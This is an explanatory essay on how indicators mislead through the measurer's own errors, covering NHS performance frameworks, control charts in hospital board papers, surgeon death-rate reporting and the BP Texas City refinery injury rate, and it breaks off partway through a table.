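# Measurement failures caused by the measurer

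## What measurers get wrong, and how the standard lists describe it

An indicator is a number that people use in place of something they cannot easily observe, called its goal. Waiting times stand for how well a hospital looks after its patients, and a test score stands for what a pupil or a computer program can do. Indicators often mislead, and much of the writing on this concerns gaming, in which people who know they are being measured change their behaviour to improve the number without serving the goal. But an indicator can also mislead when everyone it covers behaves exactly as before. The people who run it may draw a wrong conclusion from a correct number, keep using it long after it has ceased to distinguish good work from bad, or ease off because the number looks fine. These failures are the fault of the measurer, meaning whoever chooses, reads or maintains the indicator, such as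 a manager, a regulator, an insurer or a company testing its own AI system. The measured party is the person, organisation or system whose performance the indicator should show.

School league tables can fail because of the measurers or because of the schools being measured. A typical English table ranks schools by their pupils' average examination marks, or by the share of pupils who reach a certain grade. The measurers are the ministry that publishes the table and the parents who use it to choose a school. The schools are the measured party, the marks are the indicator, and good teaching is the goal. Schools can game such a measure. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) describes a survey by the newspaper *USA Today* and an American teachers' union, which found that new testing standards had led teachers to help their pupils cheat.

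School performance tables can mislead even when nobody cheats. In *Unintended Behavioural Consequences of Publishing Performance Data*, McGinnes and Muthu Elandy review the argument that location and pupils' social background explain most of the difference between schools. Published tables usually leave both out. Chance also plays a part. They cite a 2005 paper by Bird and colleagues, who found it difficult over a four-year period to identify schools that consistently improved or declined. The table still has to rank one school above another, however small the gap. A parent who assumes that the top ten schools are the ten best taught is therefore making a mistake.

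The best-known idea about failing indicators is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Suppose schools with high marks do teach better. Once a ministry hands out money according to marks, schools look for other ways to raise them, and high marks stop indicating good teaching. Theorists have since divided the law into four variants, and accounts of it usually start from optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly someone selects options or behaviour for a high value of the indicator. But a parent can misread a league table even if no school responds to it.

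### Measurement, analysis and action

Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from research on Britain's National Health Service (NHS). A 1997 government White Paper made quantitative information the main instrument for managing the service. The next year, *The NHS Performance Framework* (Goddard, Mannion and Smith, 1998) presented the process as a loop. Someone measures certain aspects of a hospital, and someone analyses the figures in light of the hospital's surroundings and the organisation's objectives. The action that follows changes the hospital, and the measuring starts again. *Targets and Gaming in Health Care in England* (2006) describes target systems in much the same way, as a form of homeostatic control, like a thermostat's, that involves stating the desired result in measurable form, monitoring performance against it, and tying feedback to the reading.

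Most of the problems arise in measurement. A scheme covers only part of what a hospital does, and incentives draw staff towards that part. Agencies that produce a result jointly each try to improve their own figure. Almost all measures are short-term. Choosing a measure encourages managers to pursue it, and the NHS chose to count exceptionally long waits rather than another aspect of waiting. Front-line staff supply many of the data and may skew them if their rewards depend on the result. Health care also changes quickly, so a scheme that nobody reviews falls behind current priorities, a danger Goddard and colleagues call ossification.

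At the analysis step, people can draw the wrong conclusions from a figure, because deprivation and other conditions outside the NHS's control can change it a great deal. The three described the analysis of performance data as still in its infancy. At the action step, the problems come from incentives. People may ignore data if nothing depends on them, but when livelihoods do, managers put the reported figure ahead of the patient, and some start to game it.

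The arrows in the 1998 diagram lead from action back to the health service. No step changes the indicators, although the text calls for constant review. *Performance Measurement in the New NHS* (Goddard and Smith, 2001), a briefing for health managers, added a step in which someone evaluates the effect of the action and changes the measurement system accordingly. A measurer who skips that step keeps using an old indicator by default.

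One organisation can be both measurer and measured. In 1998, health authorities bought care from their local hospital trusts and monitored the trusts' figures, but were also accountable for their own figures to the NHS Executive. Goddard and colleagues held 41 interviews in and around eight trusts. One health authority finance director admitted colluding with the local trust to misreport an efficiency index, because the authority could gain resources only by showing increases in care that had not happened. The director added that, once begun, the misreporting had to be kept consistent from year to year and drifted further from reality.

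### Smith's eight consequences

The list behind this work is a little older. Smith (1995), in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, drew on examples from British public services to identify eight things that can go wrong when a government publishes performance data:

1. Tunnel vision: staff concentrate on what the scheme measures and neglect what it leaves out.
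2. Suboptimisation: managers pursue narrow local objectives at the expense of the whole organisation.
3. Myopia: short-term matters crowd out long-term ones, whose results may take years to reach the indicators.
4. Measure fixation: staff pursue success on the measure rather than the objective behind it.
5. Misrepresentation: staff manipulate the data, by anything from creative accounting to fraud.
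6. Misinterpretation: whoever reads the data draws wrong conclusions about performance, because many influences on a figure are hard to allow for.
7. Gaming: managers alter their behaviour to gain a strategic advantage.
8. Ossification: an excessively rigid measurement scheme paralyses the organisation.

Smith uses "gaming" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a manager holding back this year so that next year's target stays low. Goddard and colleagues compare this to Soviet planning, where a good year brought a harder target, and report finding it in the NHS too. One trust ranked high in the efficiency tables, saw little room for further gains, and planned to fall in the rankings so that it could later get credit for improving. The everyday sense of gaming also covers much of what Smith calls measure fixation. For instance, some casualty departments employed a "hello nurse" to make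 contact with each patient within five minutes, which met a waiting target but did patients little good.

Ossification has since also come to mean keeping an outdated measure, but Smith used the term for an organisation becoming rigid. Goddard and Smith give an example from gynaecology, where using the day-case rate as an indicator may discourage hospitals from adopting newer techniques that let them treat women as outpatients. Presumably an outpatient doesn't count as a day case, so a hospital that adopted these techniques would look worse.

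Smith also grouped the eight by cause. He described a "controller" who sets objectives, receives data and corrects the organisation, and who is the measurer here. His causes include a mismatch between the goals of those who do the work and those of the principal they work for, a divergence between objectives and the measurement scheme, and an inability to measure. He traced misinterpretation and gaming to the controller's inability to process performance data, and ossification to an inability to respond to new circumstances.

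Managers do the gaming, but Smith seems to include it there because it depends on the controller misreading the data. Managers gain by holding back output only if the controller takes last year's output as the most the organisation can produce. A controller who knew each hospital's real capacity would set the same target whatever the hospital had reported.

Smith is fairly pessimistic about misinterpretation. Public services are so complicated that nobody has a realistic model of how they produce their results. A firm can stop trading where conditions turn against it, but most public organisations must carry on, so comparisons include schools and hospitals whose results reflect difficult local conditions. Even a controller who has all the facts has only bounded rationality, a limited capacity to work through information, and may misread the data systematically. In a more everyday example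 from Goddard and Smith, an outpatient clinic with many missed appointments looks badly run, when the cause may be the way appointments are set or the patients' circumstances. They also mention league tables of hospital death rates, which mislead readers unless someone allows for how ill the patients were on arrival.

### Complacency and the later lists

Complacency is not among the eight, and Goddard and colleagues did not include it in 1998 either. It had been added by January 2001, when Goddard and Smith listed nine consequences and defined complacency as "lack of ambition for improvement brought about by adequate comparative performance". A hospital with a mid-range surgical survival rate can look satisfactory, which discourages anyone from trying to improve it. Goddard and Smith add that many managers said they knew they could probably improve but were happy in the middle, where they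 attracted no attention.

Those two illustrations describe different states of mind. The surgical team concludes too much from the indicator when it takes an average survival rate as proof that all is well. The manager knows that all is not well but keeps quiet, because he has noticed that only those at the bottom get into trouble. Both let standards drift, but better analysis would help only the surgical team.

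Bouckaert and Balk published a list of thirteen "diseases" of public productivity measurement in 1991, before Smith's list. Van Thiel and Leeuw summarise the causes as wrong assumptions behind the measurement, measurement errors, and problems with the content, position and number of measures. Few of these causes require anyone to cheat. Under the "Mandelbrot disease", for example, the north of Great Britain looks more prone to fire than the rest of Europe only because it counts its fires more thoroughly. The "Pangloss disease" is the belief that nobody needs to measure government, since an inefficient government would already have changed. Bouckaert and Balk asked for management of the meaning of measurement, which is a task for measurers.

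The longer lists of the following decades classify misinterpretation, complacency and ossification differently. Mannion and Braithwaite (2012), in *Unintended consequences of performance measurement in healthcare*, found twenty dysfunctional consequences in the published evidence on the NHS and sorted them under four headings. They put ossification under poor measurement, complacency under misplaced incentives and sanctions, and misinterpretation under breach of trust, alongside gaming and bullying. The last placement is odd, because misinterpretation is an honest error.

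Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, took over much of that language and rearranged it. They reviewed 41 papers and built a typology of 48 consequences, good and bad. One group, "poor design or use of performance data", brings the three together:

- misinterpretation, which they trace to a poor understanding of the measure and its method, or to a failure to allow for everything that affects performance;
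- complacency, a reduced ambition to improve that comes from the perception that performance is satisfactory;
- "fossilization", their name for Smith's ossification, for example when a hospital declines a new procedure so as to keep its current score.

Gaming and misrepresentation are in a separate group, which covers breaches of trust and a toxic working environment. This division nearly separates the measurer's mistakes from the measured party's tricks. The exceptions are tunnel vision, measure fixation, suboptimisation and myopia, which are listed under poor design or use of data even though the staff being measured are the ones who go wrong. From the heading, Li and Evans seem to group problems by where a remedy would have to start. They do not test the grouping against data, and the groupings in earlier lists were not tested either.

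The typology shows how little attention the measurer's errors have had. Li and Evans cite sixteen papers for gaming and thirteen for misrepresentation, compared with six for fossilization and three each for misinterpretation and complacency. They also found very few examples of misinterpretation, complacency or fossilization in Evans's interviews with 147 people about the system that Cancer Care Ontario, a Canadian government agency, uses to steer regional cancer and kidney care. Van Thiel and Leeuw report an earlier survey of 104 British primary head teachers by Fitz-Gibbon, which drew comments on all of Smith's consequences except ossification.

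The evidence is too weak to show that these failures are rare. The Ontario material comes from a single interview question about unintended negative consequences, and interviewees can report a trick they have seen far more easily than a mistake they don't know they are making. The interviewer was also on the agency's staff at the time. Some of the interviewees' complaints are also close to descriptions of misinterpretation. One of the most common was "insensitivity", an assessment that ignores context and so rewards or punishes the wrong organisation. A clinical lead said that the measures contained a lot of unmeasured confounding and that someone would always be an outlier, not necessarily through any fault of their own. To the agency, that outlier would look like a poor performer.

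Mannion, in *What a performance*, expects the league tables in the government's new ten-year health plan for England to repeat the experience of the star ratings, which graded hospital trusts from 2000 to 2005. A single grade could not capture how the quality of work varied within a trust. Some trusts risked being unfairly labelled as failing. Others risked receiving a high grade while underperforming in areas the rating did not cover. Under a policy of "earned autonomy", these overrated trusts could win more freedom from central control, so the government would look less closely at them.

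### The fixed-behaviour test

None of these lists sorts failures by whether they would remain if the measured party had not reacted to the measure at all, though this question separates Smith's entries rather well. "Fixed-behaviour test" is a convenient name for the question, not an established term. A failure remains under this test if the people who rely on the indicator would still go wrong even if everyone whose work it covers carried on as if nobody were counting and recorded events honestly.

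| Smith's consequence | Does it survive if behaviour stays fixed? |
|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | No. Nobody moves effort towards the measured tasks. |
| Suboptimisation | No. No local manager has a target to chase. |
| Myopia | No. Staff give long-term work the time they gave it before. |
| Measure fixation | No. Nobody works to the number. |
| Misrepresentation | No. Honest recording errors can remain, but no manipulation. |
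| Misinterpretation | Yes. A reader can misjudge an accurate figure from an unchanged organisation. |
| Gaming | No. Managers do not hold back to protect next year's target. |
| Ossification | No in Smith's sense, since paralysis is a reaction. Yes if it means keeping a measure that has gone out of date. |

Whether complacency, the later addition, passes the test depends on who relaxes and why. It passes when a regulator sees a satisfactory figure and stops asking questions. It also passes when a hospital's leaders take a comfortable ranking at face value, because they are reading the indicator and so acting as measurers. It fails when a manager coasts in the middle of the table to stay out of the headlines, because he is reacting to being measured.

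The test does not assign blame. Gaming gets a "no" even though Smith traces it to the controller. The controller's weakness makes gaming worthwhile, but the failure occurs only if someone games the measure. Any working scheme changes behaviour. Goddard and colleagues point out that publishing performance data has no effect unless it changes what organisations and staff do. The two kinds of failure also feed each other. McGinnes and Muthu Elandy observe that providers placed in an irrational ranking may rationally respond by gaming it, so that the measurer's misreading comes first and the manipulation follows. The test helps separate these steps and assess how much damage the misreading did on its own.

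### Smith's remedies

Smith offered ten remedies and thought four of them likely to apply in most situations. Managers should involve staff at all levels in developing and running the scheme. They should keep some flexibility in how they use indicators and not rely on them exclusively for control. They should try to quantify every objective, however elusive. They should keep the whole system under constant review.

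Three more remedies matter most where objectives are vague and output is hard to measure: asking clients how satisfied they are, having experts interpret the indicators, and auditing the data. The rest address specific problems: long career prospects for staff counter myopia, using few indicators counters misinterpretation, and benchmarks independent of an organisation's past activity counter gaming.

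Some of this advice conflicts. Quantifying every objective produces many indicators, but readers cope better with few. One health authority finance director told Goddard and colleagues that there were already too many indicators, and that people would waste effort trying to discover which was the "real" one. Goddard and Smith later scored eleven techniques against their nine consequences, with a plus for each benefit and a minus for each harm. Involving staff and keeping flexibility each get a plus for every consequence, while keeping the number of indicators small gets one plus and four minuses. Year-on-year targets, which they had added to deal with complacency, make gaming worse because they reward managers who had a poor previous year. The scores are Goddard and Smith's judgement and are not based on trials.

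The most practical advice for avoiding the measurer's own errors is to treat an indicator as a "can-opener", a reason to look inside. Goddard and Smith give the example of a hospital ward whose patients stay longer than those in comparable hospitals. Slow treatment seems the obvious cause, but someone who investigates may find that the doctors make their rounds too late in the day to arrange transport, so patients who are ready to leave stay another night. In that case the indicator is accurate but the obvious interpretation is wrong, and only local knowledge can reveal the error. Goddard and Smith warn that organisations must be ready to pay for the expertise this kind of inquiry requires.

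Reviewing measures is the remedy for ossification, but changing them constantly disrupts the work of the people who collect the data and makes trends hard to follow. One way around this is Cancer Care Ontario's practice of continuing to monitor cancer indicators in an annual report after it retires them from its quarterly scorecard.

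## English hospital boards reading chance as change

Even when staff record every event honestly, managers can get a false impression from the figures, which rise and fall by chance. If a ward has 16 falls in April and 24 in May, a rise of 50%, its managers will probably want to know what went wrong, and somebody will probably supply an explanation, even if nothing on the ward has changed. Chance is one of the easier influences to allow for among the many that worried Smith, since the arithmetic is a century old, but for a long time English hospital boards did not use it.

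An NHS trust runs one or more hospitals, and its board has a duty to scrutinise the quality and safety of care. The board members, who are the measurers in this case, work from a board paper, a bundle of reports and charts that staff prepare for each meeting.

### Common-cause and special-cause variation

Walter Shewhart, who developed control charts for American factories in the 1920s, and W. Edwards Deming, who later promoted them, distinguished two sources of variation. Common-cause variation is the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process. The number of falls on a ward depends on how many frail patients it has, how busy the nights are and luck, so the total varies from month to month even when the ward works the same way. Special-cause variation comes from something in particular, such as a new floor surface or the loss of a night nurse.

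When a change has a special cause, somebody should look for it. Otherwise, asking why May was worse than April wastes time, because nothing specific to May caused the difference. If 20 falls a month is too many, the ward has to change its usual way of working.

A control chart helps a reader tell chance variation from real change. It plots the figures in time order, with a centre line at their average and a control limit on either side, usually two or three standard deviations away. The standard deviation measures how widely the figures spread around their average. A point between the limits is probably chance, while a point outside them is more likely to be a real change. If the limits are set at three standard deviations, 99.7% of the points from a stable process that follows a bell curve fall inside them.

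If falls happen independently of one another, the monthly number on a ward that averages 20 follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here about 4.5. The limits, three standard deviations either side of the average, are therefore about 7 and 33. April's 16 falls and May's 24 are both within one standard deviation of the average. The difference between two such months has a standard deviation of about 6.3, so a rise of eight is unremarkable. Even on a ward where nothing changes, falls will rise by eight or more from one month to the next about 12% of the time, which is more than once a year.

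Real falls are not quite independent, since one unsteady patient may fall three times in a week. This usually makes the counts vary more by chance, so the rise from 16 to 24 is even weaker evidence of an underlying change.

A long run of months on the same side of the centre line is unlikely to be chance, even if every month is within the limits, and most users of control charts apply a few rules of this kind. A funnel chart, a version used to compare hospitals, arranges them by number of patients. Its limits are wider for small hospitals because results from fewer patients vary more.

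### Charts in the board papers

Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues (2017), in *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures*, examined whether board members could have told chance from real change using their board papers. They picked 30 of England's 163 acute trusts at random and took one board paper from each, with dates spread from May 2013 to April 2014. The median paper was 148 pages long. The papers contained 1,488 charts, of which 589 concerned quality and safety, such as waiting times, infections, deaths and falls. Two coders, one of whom did not know the study's purpose, classified these 589 in detail.

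The coders found that 304 of the quality and safety charts gave readers nothing to judge the figures against. Another 197 included an outside standard, a trend line or both. Only 88, or 15%, gave any indication of chance, 72 through control limits and 16 through error bars. The abstract's figure is 6% because it divides by all 1,488 charts, including those on finance and staffing, which the coders did not check for control limits. Thirteen of the 30 board papers had no chart that indicated chance. Only six of the 72 charts with control limits showed how many standard deviations the limits represented, so readers of the rest could not tell how often chance alone would put a point outside them.

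One trust's chart of monthly readmissions had a prominent peak in December. When Schmidtke and colleagues redrew it with limits at three standard deviations, the peak fell within the range of chance, and a low point in May became more noticeable. A board using the original chart might well have ordered an inquiry into December and ignored May.

The survey covers what boards received, and members may have understood chance well enough to allow for it unaided. Committees below the board may also have had fuller information. But Kudrna, Bird and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, note that people looking at a time series tend to focus on the most extreme and most recent points, even when these lie within ordinary variation. In *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals,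 an interviewee described common-cause variation setting off a red flag and alarming senior managers and the board.

Most English hospital boards relied on red, amber and green (RAG) reports, which colour each figure according to whether it meets its target. *National Health Service (NHS) trust boards adopt statistical process control reporting* (Riley, Burhouse and Nicholas, 2021) describes a trust whose general surgery and rheumatology departments were both red for waiting times, each with a downward arrow. Control charts showed that general surgery was improving substantially while rheumatology was getting steadily worse. A green rating can also mislead, because a department that starts well above its target can decline for months before the colour changes. These errors arise because a single colour leaves out the department's history and the board assumes one, rather than because of chance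 variation.

### Making Data Count

The survey helped prompt a national programme called Making Data Count, which NHS Improvement, now part of NHS England, began in 2017. Its first guide, published in May 2018, explained the limitations of RAG reports and of two-point comparisons, which set one figure beside an earlier one, and introduced control charts as the alternative. A second guide (NHS England, 2019) covered how to make the charts easy to understand. The programme also offered boards a 90-minute session in which trainers replotted figures from the trust's own RAG reports as control charts.

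The programme reached 61 boards between November 2017 and July 2019. Riley and colleagues, whose lead author worked for NHS England and NHS Improvement, report that 72% of these boards had five or fewer control charts in their papers beforehand, and that about 6 to 12 months later 85% had at least six. The study had no comparison group.

An independent evaluator interviewed seven senior people from four of the boards. They said they were shocked to find that measures they had thought safe, because they were rated green or amber, needed attention. Many also saw that they had spent considerable time worrying about red ratings that reflected natural variation. This is the most direct evidence that English boards misread their figures in both directions, but it is thin, because the interviewees were volunteers who had recently attended a session designed to persuade them that boards make such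 mistakes.

Kudrna and colleagues added a comparison group. They matched ten hospitals that had taken the training with ten that had not and counted the charts in 40 board papers. Control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts in the trained hospitals, and from 0.6% to 1.2% in the others. The trained hospitals used more control charts to begin with, though, and may have been keener to change. One trained hospital went from no control charts to 72%, while two others still had none after the training.

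Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, randomised hospitals so that differences in keenness would not bias the comparison. NHS England invited 75 hospitals that were not using control charts, and 16 agreed to take part. Half received the training straight away and half joined a waiting list; one hospital withdrew. The outcome was the share of quality and safety charts that were control charts, including the small icons that the programme uses to summarise them. This share rose by 30 percentage points in the trained hospitals and by 29 points in those still waiting.

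After adjustment for their starting points, the trained hospitals were 9 percentage points ahead, with a confidence interval from 34 points behind to 52 points ahead. With only 15 hospitals, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Three of the eight waiting hospitals were also using the programme's icons before any of the eight had been trained. The method seems to have spread through published board papers, national events and word of mouth. Kudrna and colleagues had seen no sign of this "rising tide" among their untrained hospitals a few years earlier.

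None of these evaluations measured whether boards made better decisions or whether patients did better. The trial gives a small indication of how much thought accompanied the charts. Analysts can write a comment beside each chart, and the researchers found 131 comments. One explained where the limits were, about a quarter gave a reason for the variation, and about a quarter suggested an action.

The wrong type of chart can also make chance look like change. The programme teaches analysts to use an "individuals" chart, which sets its limits from the changes between successive figures, and the 2017 survey had recommended it as a default. *The I′-chart*, a 2026 paper on chart design, warns that software often steers untrained users towards this type whether or not it suits their data, and that the misapplied charts produce misleading signals. For example, a monthly infection rate varies more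 by chance in a month with few patients, so limits that stay the same width all year will sometimes raise a false alarm.

### Why correcting for chance does harm

A board that asks for an explanation of an ordinary month wastes the time of whoever has to write it, and acting on the explanation can make things worse. Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target on a table. Even with the funnel fixed directly above the target, the marbles scatter around it. Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes the four rules he compared for aiming the funnel. Rule 1 is to leave it alone. Rule 2 is to measure how far the last marble landed from the target and move the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction, which doubles the variance of the results.

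The proof is short. Let e₁, e₂, and so on be the random errors of the first marble, the second, and so on, and suppose that they are independent, average zero and have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation).

1. The funnel starts on target, so the first marble lands at e₁. The operator moves the funnel to −e₁.
2. The second marble lands at e₂ − e₁. The operator moves the funnel by the opposite of that, from −e₁ to −e₂. The earlier correction has cancelled out, and only the latest error remains in the funnel's position.
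3. The third marble lands at e₃ − e₂, the fourth at e₄ − e₃, and so on.

From the second marble onwards, each result is the difference between two independent errors. The variances of independent quantities add even when the quantities are subtracted, so the variance is 2σ² instead of σ², and the typical miss is about 41% larger. Correcting by half the error each time still raises the variance by a third.

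A manager who staffs a ward for last month's admissions is doing something very close to rule 2. Suppose monthly admissions fluctuate by chance around a steady average. If staffing matches the average, the gap between staff and need has the same variance as admissions. If staffing follows last month's figure, the gap is this month's chance fluctuation minus last month's, and its variance is twice as large. The ward tends to have idle staff after busy months and too few after quiet ones, even though the admissions figures are correct and nobody has gamed anything.

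With falls, the harm is more likely to be that managers draw a false lesson. If a ward has 24 falls in a month but its average is still 20, it will have fewer than 24 the next month nearly four times in five, whatever anyone does. This is called regression to the mean. If the manager has meanwhile reprimanded the staff or bought new alarms, the drop looks like the result of that action, and the ward keeps a remedy that doesn't work.

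Deming's other two rules are worse. Under rule 3 the operator also reverses the last error, but measures the correction from the target instead of from the funnel's last position, so the marbles swing from side to side in ever wider arcs. Under rule 4 the operator places the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed. Reshef notes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that the results then get further and further from the target. An organisation that sets each year's plan at the previous year's result is following something like rule 4.

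The demonstration depends on the process being stable. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that the conditions for it seldom occur in industries such as chemicals, where engineers have adjusted continuous processes with excellent results for decades. The demonstration and the objection can both be right, because the effect of correction depends on the correlation ρ between successive errors. The variance under rule 2 is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so correction doubles the variance when ρ is zero, makes no difference when ρ is one half, and reduces it when ρ is higher. In a chemical plant, a temperature that is too high now will probably still be too high in a minute. Some hospital figures, such as admissions during a flu epidemic, behave the same way. So a manager first has to find out whether the process is stable, which a RAG rating cannot show.

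### Surgeons' death rates

Ignoring chance can also lead a reader to conclude that all is well. In June 2013 the NHS in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in several specialties, in the hope of exposing poor surgeons, helping patients choose and encouraging improvement. The following month, Kate Walker and colleagues asked in *The Lancet* whether individual surgeons did enough operations for the figures to do this. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) summarises their answer. A heart surgeon does about 100 operations a year, but a typical bowel cancer surgeon does about ten. The number of operations would have to be ten times higher to give a 60% chance of detecting a bowel surgeon who was truly performing poorly.

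Pooling several years of data helps some specialties more than others. Over three years, about three-quarters of surgeons doing hip fracture and cardiac operations had enough cases. The share was 17% for bowel cancer operations and 9% for operations to remove the gullet or stomach. Walker warned that low case numbers lead to "false complacency".

A surgeon's published death figures can look reassuring and still be weak evidence that the surgeon is safe. Suppose the normal death rate for an operation is 2%, but one surgeon in ten has a true rate of 4%. In 50 operations, a surgeon with the higher rate will have two deaths on average, and will have two or fewer about 68% of the time. A surgeon with the normal rate will have two or fewer about 92% of the time. A patient who learns that a surgeon had no more than two deaths in 50 operations should therefore lower the estimated chance that this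 surgeon has the higher rate only from 10% to about 7.5%.

Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, repeated the exercise with the figures the NHS had published for six kinds of operation. For colon cancer, the median surgeon had 55 cases over three years, and about 3% of patients died within 90 days. At that volume, only about 20% of surgeons whose true death rate was three times the median would have stood out. For thyroid surgery, where fewer than one patient in 1,000 dies, a surgeon is unlikely to do enough operations in a career to reveal even a fivefold rate. In an example from *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons*, a surgeon doing 50 operations a year has to exceed five times the average death rate to fall outside limits of three standard deviations.

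According to Harrison and colleagues, every surgeon but one was rated acceptable in the published data. This is weak evidence that the surgeons were safe, because nearly all of them would have passed the test even if some had been dangerous.

Boards can mistake chance for change whether or not surgeons react to publication. London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *No evidence of 'gaming' following publication of patient death rates* describes a later study of bowel cancer surgery in England by Vallance and colleagues, which found no evidence that surgeons were turning away high-risk patients to protect their figures, the usual worry about publication. Results for planned operations improved after publication, but the study was observational and cannot show that publication was the reason. Publishing the figures may have encouraged surgical teams to do better while giving patients almost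 no help in choosing a surgeon.

Walker's group recommended reporting results for the whole surgical team or hospital where numbers are small, and choosing outcomes more common than death. Harrison and colleagues agreed and also suggested monitoring consecutive cases continuously to detect deterioration early.

### Whether control charts delay action

A critic of control charts can make a good argument from the surgeons' figures that boards trained to disregard ordinary fluctuation will also disregard the early stages of a real decline. Patients may be harmed while the board waits for a point to cross a control limit.

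The table tests this on the ward with 20 falls a month by comparing three rules for raising an alarm. It again assumes that the number of falls follows a Poisson distribution, and it counts only alarms about increases.

| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarms while the average stays at 20 | Chance of catching a jump to 30 in its first month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight or more falls above last month | 12% of months | 64% |
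| Above two standard deviations (29 falls or more) | 3% of months | 60% |
| Above three standard deviations (34 falls or more) | 0.3% of months | 26% |

The critic is right that limits at three standard deviations are slow to detect real increases. They miss a 50% increase in its first month three times out of four, and take almost four months on average to detect it. For a smaller rise, to 25 falls a month, the average wait is about 20 months. A board that used only this rule could let a bad ward continue for well over a year.

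Comparing each month with the last is a poor alternative, however. A chart with limits at two standard deviations detects the jump to 30 nearly as often, with about a quarter of the false alarms. If the rate rises to 25 and stays there, the month-to-month comparison has roughly a one in three chance of detecting the rise in the first month. After that, both months are at the new rate, so the comparison no longer shows the rise. The chart still compares each month with the old average of 20, and it raises an alarm after about four months on average.

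So the delay depends on where the measurer sets the limits. The 2017 survey suggests that boards should weigh the consequences of an unnecessary investigation against those of a missed problem, which differ between measures, and perhaps show both sets of limits. A hospital should probably tolerate more false alarms about deaths than about late letters. This makes it more worrying that so few of the charts in either study stated where the limits were.

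Other rules detect small, lasting changes sooner. In *Run Charts Revisited*, Anhøj and Olesen (2014) simulated two rules, one that flags unusually long runs on one side of the middle line and one that flags unusually few crossings of it. These picked up moderate to large shifts while giving false signals about 5% of the time. The popular rule of looking for several rising or falling points in a row did so badly that they questioned its use, though the 2017 survey had listed it among the patterns that boards could learn. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the monthly excesses over a reference level, so a string of slightly bad months can eventually trigger a signal just as one very bad month would. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* cites a comparison of four chart types by Neuburger and colleagues, which found that CUSUM quickly identified rises in adverse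 events.

Hospital trials also count against the objection that control charts mainly delay action. Schmidtke and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which the charts reduced harm, one by lowering hospital-acquired infections and the other by lowering adverse events in surgery. If the charts had mainly delayed action, we would expect more harm. In both trials, though, an outside organisation produced the charts. Kudrna and colleagues report that the surgical trial, in France, also gave departments three days of training, structured meetings and logbooks, so the charts may not explain all of the improvement. Putting more charts in board papers would not necessarily bring the same benefit.

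The term "common cause" can also delay action, because it is easy to hear as "nothing to worry about". A ward can be stable at 20 falls a month and still be dangerous. To address this, Making Data Count uses separate icons to show whether the figure is changing and whether the process can be relied on to meet its target. A stable process that always misses its target gets a grey icon for variation and an orange one for the target. Nobody needs to wait for a signal before acting on such a process, because it will keep missing its target until somebody changes how the work is done.

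## The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery

BP's oil refinery in Texas City, 30 miles from Houston, had a low injury rate compared with the industry average, and the figure was broadly right. Managers there and the executives above them in London mistakenly treated it as evidence that the plant was unlikely to blow up.

An explosion hit the Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, and two inquiries published their findings in early 2007. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) is the report of the federal accident investigation, in which staff held 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. At the Board's urging, BP also set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel examined safety management at all five of BP's American refineries,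 and its charter left the causes of the explosion to other investigators.

### The explosion

That morning, after a month of maintenance, operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into the unit's 170-foot distillation tower without letting any out. The tower's gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, and it showed the level falling while the tower filled. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

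The liquid eventually spilled into a pipe at the top, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves, which released it into a drum with a tall stack open to the air. The drum was not connected to a flare, which refineries use to burn off escaping gas. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported 180 people injured, and the Baker panel reported more than 170.

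### What BP took the injury rate to show

BP's main safety figure was the recordable injury rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers. Unlike the official American version, BP's rate included deaths, but it counted a death the same as an injury. On a site with 1,800 workers, one death raises the rate by about 0.06, as much as a sprained wrist that needs medical treatment.

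Before the explosion, Texas City's injury rate was a third of the industry average, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, even though three workers had died there in 2004. In July of that year, the site's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

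BP based bonuses partly on the same injury rate. In the bonus scheme used at Texas City, cost categories made up 50% of the total and safety 10%, and for 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. Managers' individual performance contracts also covered deaths, days off work through injury, and vehicle accidents. Neither the scheme nor the contracts included a measure of process safety, the control of leaks, fires and explosions. The refinery's process safety group kept its own figures on matters such as equipment inspections and relief valve tests, but these did not affect anyone's bonus.

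BP's vice-president responsible for health, safety and the environment in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not, because injury rates had improved. The Baker panel found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety at its American refineries, which gave the company a false sense of confidence.

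After incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, Britain's Health and Safety Executive had already warned the company that injury rates were not a reliable guide to major accidents, and that it needed measures aimed specifically at those accidents. The American investigators found that some BP managers, including senior executives, knew little about the lessons from Grangemouth.

### The warnings that managers discounted

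Texas City's managers had plenty of evidence about the state of the plant. They often received it along with the good news about injuries, sometimes in the same document.

| When | Evidence about injuries | Evidence about the plant |
|---|---|---|
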